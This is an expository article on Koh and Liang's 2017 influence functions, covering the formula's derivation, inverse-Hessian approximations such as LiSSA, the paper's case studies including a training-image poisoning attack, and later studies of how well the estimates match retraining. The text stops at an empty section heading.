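# Koh and Liang's 2017 influence functions and early tests of their accuracy

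## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training example

An influence function estimates how a trained model changes when the weight of a training example changes slightly. It comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few unusual data points cannot greatly distort. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning to estimate how a model's prediction would change if a particular training example had been missing. Retraining without the example measures this directly, but doing so for every example in a data set of 55,000 takes 55,000 training runs. The influence function gives an estimate from one trained model. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

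The formula was decades old by 2017. Koh and Liang cite an unpublished 1972 memorandum by L. A. Jaeckel of Bell Laboratories on the "infinitesimal jackknife", an early form of the idea. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", the rate at which an estimate changes as the data change. Cook's *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) measured how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) for the formula itself. Experiments in this tradition were small, and one from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang's main technical addition was a way to evaluate the formula efficiently on far larger problems.

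### The formula

A model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits an example z. Averaging the loss over the n training examples gives the empirical risk,

R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)],

which training tries to minimize. Call the minimizing parameters θ₀. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the vector of the loss's p first derivatives, one per parameter. The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the empirical risk at θ₀, and it describes how sharply the risk curves in each direction.

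Leave-one-out retraining means training the model again without one example. The resulting change in the parameters, or in the loss on a test example, is the removed example's actual effect. The influence function predicts this effect.

To derive it, give one example z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the minimum moves from θ₀ to a new point θ(ε). At that point the gradient of the new objective is zero:

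∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Write Δ for the shift θ(ε) − θ₀. When ε is small, Δ is small as well, and a first-order expansion around θ₀ gives

∇R(θ₀) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ₀)] Δ ≈ 0.

The first term vanishes because θ₀ minimizes R. The term ε ∇²L(z, θ₀) Δ multiplies two small quantities, so it is negligible beside the others. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ₀), or

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Per unit of added weight, then, the parameters move by −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀). Every training example already carries a weight of 1/n in the empirical risk, so setting ε = −1/n removes z altogether. The predicted change in the parameters is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀). For a test example z′, the chain rule turns this into a predicted effect on the test loss:

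predicted effect = (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

A positive value means that removing z should raise the test loss, so z was helpful for z′, while a negative value marks a harmful example. The sign convention varies between papers. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to z, which has the opposite sign.

Each assumption supports a particular step of the derivation. If θ₀ is not an exact minimum, ∇R(θ₀) is not zero and the expansion keeps an extra term, although near a minimum the term's main contribution is the same for every training example. If the risk is not twice differentiable, the Hessian used in the expansion may not exist. Strict convexity, which means that the risk curves upward in every direction, guarantees a single minimum for the parameters to move to. Koh and Liang take it to include a positive definite Hessian, one with positive curvature in every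 direction, which ensures that H⁻¹ exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate these conditions, because their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and developers rarely train them to convergence.

The inverse Hessian also distinguishes the formula from a plain measure of similarity between examples. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST digit collection. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. With the full formula, they found training 7s that made the test 7 harder to recognize. An example has more influence when its gradient points in a direction where the other training data vary little,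 because changing the model's parameters in that direction raises the loss on those data only slightly.

### A fit to four numbers

For example, a model might fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 using the loss (x − θ)²/2. The mean minimizes the empirical risk, so θ₀ = 4. Each example's loss has second derivative 1, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on the last point is θ₀ − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 10 will shift θ by (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual shift is −2.

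The estimate falls short by a quarter, even though the problem satisfies every assumption, because the derivation holds for an infinitesimal ε and removal sets ε = −1/4. With extra weight ε on the point 10, the exact fit is 4 + 6ε/(1 + ε), which expands to 4 + 6ε − 6ε² + 6ε³ and so on. At ε = −1/4, the first three terms after the 4 are −1.5, −0.375 and −0.094, and the full series after the 4 sums to −2. The influence function keeps only the first of these terms. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, work out such series to any order for general models. Giordano, Stephenson and Liu (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, prove that error bounds for the first-order estimate alone hold for finite data sets.

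Predicting the test loss adds a second approximation. Suppose the test point is 5. Its loss is 0.5 at θ = 4 and 4.5 at θ = 2, so removing 10 raises it by 4. The formula predicts a rise of 1.5 because it also treats the test loss as a straight line. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), which applies the method to data for the Ariel space mission, likewise warns that the estimate can diverge from the true effect as influences grow.

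When each of the four points is removed in turn, the predicted shifts are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −1.5, and the actual shifts are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and −2. Researchers usually compare such lists by correlation. Pearson's R measures how closely the pairs fall along a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how well one list reproduces the ranking of the other. Both equal 1 here, although every prediction is a quarter too small. Correlation can be high even when the errors are large, because neither measure is affected by a wrong scale or a constant offset. For a mean of n points, the prediction falls short by 1/n of the actual effect, so the error shrinks quickly as the data set grows.

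### Avoiding the full Hessian

For a model with p parameters and n training examples, calculating the formula exactly takes on the order of np² operations to build the Hessian and p³ to invert it. Koh and Liang's model for all ten MNIST digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters would have a trillion entries.

The formula uses H⁻¹ only in a product with a vector. Methods for approximating that product use the Hessian-vector product Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v. A 1994 algorithm by Barak Pearlmutter computes Hv without building H. For one example, this takes about as long as computing the gradient, typically O(p).

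Multiplying in the right order reduces the computation further. Since H is symmetric, one can first compute s = H⁻¹ ∇L(z′, θ₀) for the test example z′. The predicted effect of removing any training example z is then the dot product (1/n) s · ∇L(z, θ₀). This requires only one product with H⁻¹ per test example, whereas starting with the training gradients would require n. The method still needs one gradient per training example, and *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling these methods up, treats storing or recomputing those gradients as a separate bottleneck.

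Koh and Liang describe two ways to find s. The first, conjugate gradients, treats H⁻¹v as the u that minimizes ½uᵀHu − vᵀu and searches for it with Hessian-vector products. It reaches the exact answer in p iterations and often a good approximation much sooner, but every iteration passes through the whole training set.

### LiSSA

The cheaper method, which Koh and Liang call "stochastic estimation", comes from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. Its usual name is LiSSA, for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues designed it to train convex models, and Koh and Liang borrowed the part that estimates an inverse Hessian times a vector. That part rests on the matrix version of the geometric series,

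H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

where I is the identity matrix. Applied to a vector v, the partial sums follow a simple rule: multiply the current sum by I − H and add v. LiSSA replaces H in this rule with the Hessian of a single random example:

1. Set u = v.
2. Draw a training example at random, let H_sample be the Hessian of its loss, and replace u with v + (I − H_sample)u.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run t times.
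4. Carry out r such runs with fresh random draws and average the results.

Because the single-example Hessians average to H, the expected value of u after t steps equals the partial sum of the series. Averaging over r runs reduces the noise. Each step requires one Hessian-vector product, so estimating the influence of all n training examples takes O(np + rtp) operations. On MNIST, Koh and Liang used 10 runs of 5,000 steps. This drew 50,000 samples, fewer than the 55,000 training examples, and the estimates still closely tracked the results of retraining. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas for the two methods imply that the exact calculation would take almost 5,000 times as many operations.

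Agarwal and colleagues restricted their analysis to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, because the product of one example's Hessian and a vector is easy to compute for these models. Koh and Liang used Pearlmutter's algorithm to extend the method to other models with the same amount of computation per step.

The series does not always converge, as an example with one parameter shows. With H = 0.5 and v = 1, u goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is 1/0.5. With H = 2.5, u goes 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, swinging further and further to either side of the correct answer, 0.4. With H = −0.5, u goes 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and grows without limit.

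Scaling down the loss stops the values from swinging. Multiplying the loss by 0.2 reduces a curvature of 2.5 to 0.5. The values then converge to 2, the inverse of 0.5, and multiplying that result by 0.2 gives 0.4, the inverse of the original curvature. Koh and Liang assume the loss is scaled so that no single example's curvature exceeds 1 in any direction. Where they have no such bound, they tune the scaling factor until the series converges.

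A positive scaling factor cannot correct a negative curvature, but damping can, by adding a positive constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. With λ = 1, a curvature of −0.5 becomes 0.5 and the values again approach 2. The undamped inverse is −2, however, so damping makes the values converge by changing the problem. Damping also affects flat directions. If the curvature is 0.01, a damping of 0.01 halves its inverse. Many later implementations also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that this helps because the matrix has no negative curvature, so any amount of damping makes it safely invertible.

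### Batch size, step count and faster solvers

Users of LiSSA have to choose a scaling factor, a number of steps and a batch size (the number of examples to average in each step). Koh and Liang left these largely to trial and error. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, derive all three from the Gauss-Newton Hessian's largest eigenvalue (the greatest curvature in any direction) and its trace (the sum of the curvatures over all directions). Both can be estimated from Hessian-vector products with random vectors.

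Their rule sets the scaling factor to 1 divided by the sum of the largest eigenvalue and the damping. The batch size should be at least about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. The number of steps is proportional to the largest eigenvalue divided by the damping. With a damping of 5, ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, needs batches of about 100 images and 150 steps. Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, needs about 200 tokens (word fragments) per batch and 2,000 steps. These modest numbers depend on heavy damping. With a damping of 0.01, which Koh and Liang used for a small convolutional network, the same rule would require about 54,000 steps on ResNet-18.

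LiSSA sometimes needs more than one example per step, hence the requirement on batch size. Klochkov and Liu construct a classification task in which LiSSA's expected value converges to the right answer while the expected squared error of a run grows without limit. The same can happen with one parameter. Suppose a fifth of the examples have curvature 2.5 and the rest have curvature 0. The average curvature is 0.5, the value that converged above, but each step multiplies the current u by −1.5 or by 1. The average square of that multiplier is 1.25, so the spread of the runs keeps growing. Averaging two examples per step lowers that average square to 0.75, which keeps the spread bounded. Koh and Liang's cap on every single example's curvature also prevents the problem, but it requires a smaller scaling factor and therefore more steps.

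Klochkov and Liu found that LiSSA converged faster on ResNet-18 with batches of 100 or 200 than with batches of 10, even when they averaged ten runs of the small batches. They also compared LiSSA with a modified form of retraining that keeps the model close to its trained parameters and outputs. The two results agreed for some training images, were both near zero for others, and were both large but different for a third set. Klochkov and Liu suggest that for the third set, retraining moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, which a better solver would not fix.

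The series converges most slowly in flat directions, where curvature is low. It comes within 1 percent of the answer after seven terms when the curvature is 0.5, but takes about 460 terms when the curvature is 0.01. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping early acts much like adding damping equal to 1 divided by the product of the scaling factor and the number of steps. Stopping early therefore suppresses the flat directions most, and in the paper's experiments on two image data sets, predictions got markedly worse without those directions.

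Their remedy, the ASTRA algorithm, combines LiSSA's iterations with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature that takes little computation to invert. EK-FAC alone gives a quick but biased answer that more computing time cannot improve. ASTRA uses EK-FAC to even out the curvature so that the iterations progress at a similar rate in all directions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA can take thousands.

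To test whether the extra precision mattered, Wang and colleagues retrained models on random halves of the training data and compared the ranking of the outcomes with the predicted ranking. ASTRA's Spearman correlation was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging predictions over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional image classifier, the averaged ASTRA predictions scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC's. Some of the error in earlier influence estimates for neural networks therefore came from computing the inverse product inaccurately, not from the formula. However, these scores measure how well the predictions rank large subsets, and they provide little evidence about whether the predicted effect of removing one example has the right size.

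## What Koh and Liang used the estimates for

Koh and Liang used influence functions to explain predictions, attack models through their training data, trace errors to an unrepresentative training set, and find wrong labels. All four uses depend on a few training examples having far more influence than the rest.

### High loss and unusual directions

Logistic regression gives an input x the label y, either 1 or −1, with probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and its gradient is −σ(−yθᵀx) y x. For a training example (x, y) and a test example (x′, y′), the general formula then becomes

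predicted effect = (1/n) · y′y · σ(−y′θᵀx′) · σ(−yθᵀx) · x′ᵀH⁻¹x.

The product y′y is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training example. It is close to 0 for an example the model fits confidently and close to 1 for one it gets badly wrong. Examples with a high training loss therefore have more influence, and a few outliers can dominate the fit.

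Without H⁻¹, the last factor would be x′ᵀx, the ordinary inner product. If all inputs have the same length, ranking them by this product is the same as ranking them by distance from the test example, as a nearest-neighbour search does. In logistic regression, H is a weighted covariance matrix of the training inputs, so its inverse gives more weight to directions in which those inputs vary little.

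Including H⁻¹ can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose images have only two pixels, which usually brighten together. The curvature might be 0.18 in the direction where both brighten and 0.02 in the direction where one brightens as the other darkens. A training image (1, 0) and a test image (0.5, 1) have an inner product of 0.5, but with H⁻¹ the product is −8.3. The sign changes because the images differ in which pixel is brighter, and H⁻¹ multiplies that difference by 50 but their shared brightness by less than 6. If both images have the same label, the training image is harmful to the test image.

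In Koh and Liang's MNIST experiment, some training 7s made a test 7 harder to recognize, but a nearest-neighbour search would have counted them as helpful. Leaving out the training-loss factor made many images with almost no influence appear to have a lot. These comparisons use the full influence function as the standard, so they show that nearest neighbours give different answers, but only retraining can show which answers are right.

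Cui's later analysis of actual removal effects, *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), supports the same two factors. It covers linear models with convex losses and about as many parameters as training examples. Removing an example changes the parameters most when its gradient points in a flat direction of the loss, and the average change shrinks with the example's distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to the other. This agrees with the formula, because correctly labelled examples far from the boundary have a low loss. However, Cui's main analysis assumes noise-free labels, so it doesn't cover wrongly labelled examples, which have a very high loss when they are far from the boundary.

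### Two classifiers and one fish

For the first case study, Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images per class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One was Inception v3, a deep image network, with every layer frozen except the top one. Training only that layer amounts to logistic regression on the frozen layers' features. The other was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function kernel, which classifies an image by its similarity to training images, measured on raw pixels. Koh and Liang smoothed the SVM's loss before computing influence.

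The SVM and the Inception model both correctly classified a test image of a fish. In the SVM, a training image's influence fell to almost nothing as its pixel distance from the test image grew. Nearby fish images mostly helped the classification and nearby dog images mostly hurt it, so the SVM behaved much like a nearest-neighbour search. In the Inception model, influence had much less to do with pixel distance. Both fish and dog images could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful were of dogs. Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images for each model that Inception had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, while the SVM had matched images superficially.

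That conclusion comes from looking at a few images for one prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, checked influence estimates by retraining. They used BERT, a language model, and trained only the last 4 of its 12 layers and the output layer, on 10,000 examples per task. For each test example, they retrained the model without the 10% of training examples that had the most positive influence on the prediction. The model's confidence in its prediction fell by an average of 6.0% for judging the sentiment of a sentence and 11.6% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% on the first task and raised it by 0.1% on the second. Removing the examples with the most negative influence raised confidence by only 0.2% and 2.0%, so there is better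 evidence that the estimates identify examples that supported a prediction than examples that opposed it.

Han and colleagues also showed how such examples can help explain a prediction. Their model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". In both the training pairs that most supported this prediction and those that most opposed it, the second sentence was made largely of words from the first, but the opposing pairs were labelled as cases where the second sentence did not follow. This suggests that the model relied partly on word overlap, which would sometimes lead to wrong predictions.

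### Changing a training image

An influence function can also estimate what happens when someone alters a training example instead of removing it. Replacing z with an altered version z* removes the weight 1/n from z and gives it to z*, so the predicted change in the test loss is

−(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z*, θ₀) − ∇L(z, θ₀)].

In the earlier fit to 1, 2, 3 and 10, replacing 10 with 4 is predicted to shift the mean by −1.5. The mean falls from 4 to 2.5, so the prediction is exact. The estimate for removing 10 had an error because removal also took away a quarter of the total curvature, whereas replacement leaves the curvature unchanged. In most models, replacing a point also changes the curvature, so the estimate is again approximate.

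The formula applies to changes of any size in a training example, including a different word or label. For small changes to a continuous input, such as an image's pixels, one can differentiate the formula with respect to the input. The derivative shows which features of the training example matter most to a given prediction and how an attacker could alter the example to raise the loss on a chosen test image.

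Koh and Liang tested such attacks on the Inception model, which had correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. They attacked each of the 591 separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction for 335 of the 591 (57%). Altering two reversed 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one. A single altered image could also reverse several predictions, as one did for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog. Koh and Liang measured these effects by retraining the model on the altered data, so the results do not depend on the influence estimates being accurate. They report no comparison with other ways of choosing the changes.

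The altered images looked the same as the originals. Their pixel values rounded to the same 8-bit values, so saving them as 8-bit files would have erased the changes. Koh and Liang point out that the attack might be detectable in the network's features. Measured in pixels, the images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in features, they moved by about as much as the average distance.

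The attack exploits directions in which the training data vary little, so Koh and Liang expected it to be harder with more data. Ambiguous or mislabelled images were effective targets because their high loss makes them influential. The image used against the dog photographs showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. An equivalent attack on SVMs dates from 2012, but it had to change the training images visibly.

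### Four children in a hospital data set

The third case study concerned domain mismatch, in which the training data differ from the data the model is used on. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training set had about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features each. It included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

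As a baseline, they checked whether the model's coefficient for being a child stood out, but 14 other features had larger coefficients. They then picked a misclassified child from the test set at random and estimated the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The 4 remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned was strongly helpful, and the other three were strongly harmful. Differentiating with respect to the inputs showed that the feature for being a child contributed much of this influence.

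The result follows from the formula, because only 4 of the 20,000 patients had a nonzero value for that feature and the other data did little to constrain its coefficient. But Koh and Liang had created the problem themselves, and they started from a wrong prediction for a child. Reading coefficients is also a weak baseline, because anyone who suspected that the model fails on children could find the same problem by counting the children in the training data.

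### Finding wrong labels

To find wrong labels without a trusted test set, Koh and Liang used self-influence, the predicted effect of removing an example on the loss for that same example. In logistic regression, it is

self-influence = (1/n) · σ(−yθᵀx)² · xᵀH⁻¹x.

Self-influence is never negative, because removing an example from training does not lower the model's loss on that example. A typical, correctly labelled example has low self-influence, since the model would learn the same answer from similar examples. A wrongly labelled example often has higher self-influence because few similar examples share its label.

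Sorting by training loss uses only the factor σ(−yθᵀx). Self-influence also depends on xᵀH⁻¹x, which is large for unusual inputs. This can help identify a mislabelled example when the model has partly adapted to its wrong label. For instance, a mislabelled email full of rare words can shift the coefficients of those words towards its wrong label, which reduces its own loss.

Koh and Liang tested the method on the Enron spam data, with 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails. They trained logistic regression on word counts after flipping a random 10% of the training labels. They then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects each wrong label. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking emails in order of self-influence found wrong labels faster than checking by highest training loss or at random, and it restored test accuracy with fewer checks. Such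 a search needs only a good ranking, so it can tolerate some error in the size of the estimates. This matters because Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions typically underestimate the effects of removing training data on the dog-fish and Enron datasets.

The method can also find errors that nobody planted. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST images by self-influence under a small convolutional network and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. They call self-influence better grounded than training loss but did not compare the two.

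### Wrong labels in deep networks

The trained part of the model was convex in all four of Koh and Liang's case studies, so the studies' success is not evidence that influence functions work on deep networks with all layers trained. A deep network can fit nearly all of the wrong labels in its training data, and the loss and gradients on those examples are then small.

*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) compares Koh and Liang's estimator with training loss in such networks. It also tests TracIn, which needs no Hessian and instead adds up products of gradients from several points during training. The experiments used three image data sets with 20% of the labels corrupted, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 20% of the answers corrupted. The image classifiers were ResNets, and the model for GSM8K was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, fine-tuned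 with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The table gives the percentage of corrupted examples among the 20% that each method ranked most suspicious.

| Data | Random order | Training loss | Koh and Liang's estimator | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 79.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.0 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet | 20.0 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 46.4 |
| GSM8K | 20.0 | 28.4 | 67.2 | 78.4 |

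On GSM8K, Koh and Liang's estimator was far better than training loss at finding corrupted labels. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, neither method beat a random order by more than about a percentage point. The estimator's lead on CIFAR-100 was not stable, since among the top 30%, it found 45.0% of the corrupted labels and training loss found 49.5%.

TracIn's advantage probably comes from using earlier versions of the model, which had not yet fitted the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It measures each method by its AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random wrong label above a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a set of images where 40% of the human labels were wrong, a vision transformer's training loss scored 0.980 after two passes through the data and 0.757 after forty. TracIn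 scored 0.934 using five saved versions of the model, so the loss from the early version was both simpler to use and more accurate.

With fully trained models, loss scored an average of 0.838 across 22 image settings, and self-influence scored 0.827. But Li and colleagues computed self-influence without the inverse Hessian, which reduces it to little more than the size of the gradient. Their result is evidence against that shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the factor that distinguished self-influence from loss on the Enron emails would have helped. Their own method, which compares the pattern of an example's gradient with the average pattern for each class and ignores the gradient's size, scored 0.949.

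Koh and Liang flipped labels at random, and such errors are also easier to find than many real ones. In the same vision transformer, self-influence scored 0.912 when 20% of labels were wrong at random, but 0.837 when human annotators had made a similar share of errors. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared four ways of using TracIn scores to find bad data. Self-influence found random flips best, but it did worse when few labels were wrong or when the errors affected only one class. None of the four reliably found anomalous inputs, such as clothing images mixed into a set of handwritten digits.

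## How well the estimates match retraining without one example

The influence function estimates how a model would have turned out without a particular training example. Koh and Liang checked these estimates against leave-one-out retraining on three models, each further from the formula's assumptions than the last. For each model, they chose a misclassified test example, picked the training examples with the largest predicted effects on its loss, and retrained without each of them in turn. They report similar results for other test examples.

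### Three tests from 2017

Koh and Liang first tested a logistic regression model trained on all ten MNIST digits. A penalty on large parameters made its risk strictly convex, so removing an example broke only the assumption that the change in weight is infinitesimal. For the 500 most influential images, the predicted effects closely matched the effects measured by retraining, with both conjugate gradients and LiSSA. Using one LiSSA run instead of the usual ten gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

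The second model was a linear support vector machine that distinguished 1s from 7s. It used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's score for the correct label. This loss falls in a straight line until s reaches 1 and is zero after that, so it has a corner at 1 and no curvature anywhere else. Koh and Liang set the derivatives at the corner to zero, so the only curvature left in the Hessian came from the penalty on large weights. With this Hessian, the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing an example.

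A model with one weight w shows why this goes wrong. Suppose that s equals w for 60 training examples and −w for 40 mislabelled ones, and that the penalty is 0.005w². The risk is lowest at w = 1, where the loss on the 60 examples has its corner. Removing one mislabelled example leaves the minimum at 1, because a larger w would raise the loss on the other 39 without lowering it on the 60. But the formula divides by the penalty's curvature, which is only 0.01, so it predicts that w will double to 2.

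Koh and Liang's remedy was to round off the corner:

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)).

This function approaches the hinge loss as t approaches 0. Its curvature is 1/(4t) at the corner and almost zero far from it, so the Hessian now depends on how many examples lie close to the corner. In the one-weight model with t = 0.001, the 60 examples add 150 to the curvature, and the predicted shift drops from 1 to 0.00007.

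Koh and Liang used SmoothHinge only to compute influence. They trained the SVM with the original hinge loss, and used the same loss when retraining it without each of the 100 most influential images. Predicted and actual effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1. Koh and Liang suggest smoothing other non-differentiable models in the same way, including neural networks with ReLU units. Their own network used the smooth tanh function, so it was not a test of this suggestion.

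The third model was a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on 10% of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and further training lowered its loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing each image was 0.86.

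### Why the formula can work before training converges

Koh and Liang also give an argument for using the formula near a minimum but not at it. Let θₛ be the parameters where training stopped, and let g be the gradient of the empirical risk there, which is no longer zero. Giving an example z extra weight ε changes the gradient to g + ε∇L(z, θₛ) and the Hessian to H + ε∇²L(z, θₛ). A Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the risk, then moves the parameters by

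−[H + ε∇²L(z, θₛ)]⁻¹ [g + ε∇L(z, θₛ)] ≈ −H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ).

The approximation drops terms that contain ε² or the product of ε and g. Two terms remain. One is −H⁻¹g, the step that the model would take on the full training set, which is the same for every z. The other is the influence function's estimate. To first order, the shared term adds the same amount to every change in test loss, so it could make every prediction wrong by that amount without lowering the correlation of 0.86.

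The argument concerns one Newton step, whereas real retraining takes many steps on a loss surface that may not be convex. The test of the convolutional network used real retraining, but under favourable conditions. The network was tiny because retraining a larger one so many times would have taken a lot of computation, and the 100 images were those with the largest predicted effects. Koh and Liang also used a warm start, starting retraining from the already trained parameters and running it for 30,000 steps, 6% as many as in the original training. A warm start tends to keep the model close to its old parameters, where a local approximation works best, while training from scratch could lead to a different minimum.

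### Tests on wider and deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result held for other networks. They began with Iris, a data set with measurements of 150 flowers, and used networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They examined the training examples with the largest predicted effects on the test example with the highest loss. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.508 without it.

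Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. LiSSA did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so its approximation can't explain most of the error on Iris. Basu and colleagues partly blame high curvature, which makes a local approximation lose accuracy sooner. In one experiment, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

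They then trained a network like Koh and Liang's on the same share of MNIST. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 top-ranked training images again correlated well with retraining, although Spearman's ρ ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38 depending on the test image. The correlations were much lower for 100 images around the 30th percentile of influence. Some of that drop would occur even if the errors were no larger, because the predicted effects of those images are nearly equal and a small error can change their order. Even so, Koh and Liang's 0.86 applies only to the most influential examples.

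For larger networks, Basu and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects of removing each of the 40 most influential training images, again with a warm start. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay. It covers two test images from each data set, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
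|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were generally worst for ResNet-50, the deepest network. Weight decay did not reliably improve them. On the hardest CIFAR-10 image, VGG13 scored 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it. Each column uses a single test image, so small differences between networks mean little.

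On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, both correlations for ResNet-50 were below 0.15 on each of two test images. But when Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one training image. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the formula's accuracy, and Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

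### Whether the validation was at fault

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the apparent fragility may come from how researchers validate the estimates. They ran a version of the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests, so the declines they saw on Iris could partly reflect chance.

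Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for that layer's parameters. This setup is close to logistic regression, as was Koh and Liang's with the Inception model, so the result gives little evidence about how accurate the estimates are for networks in which every layer can change.

They also object to Spearman's ρ, showing two sets of estimates that both score about 0.85 although only one closely follows the actual effects. This is a fair reason to distrust high scores, but it does not explain why so many scores were low.

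Epifano and colleagues make a stronger case against warm starts. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST. The jump suggests that the model had left its original minimum, so the measured change was not simply the effect of the missing example. Even with repeated runs, their correlations fell sharply on larger networks, as Basu and colleagues had found. Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish exactly where or why the validation fails.

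### The proximal Bregman response function

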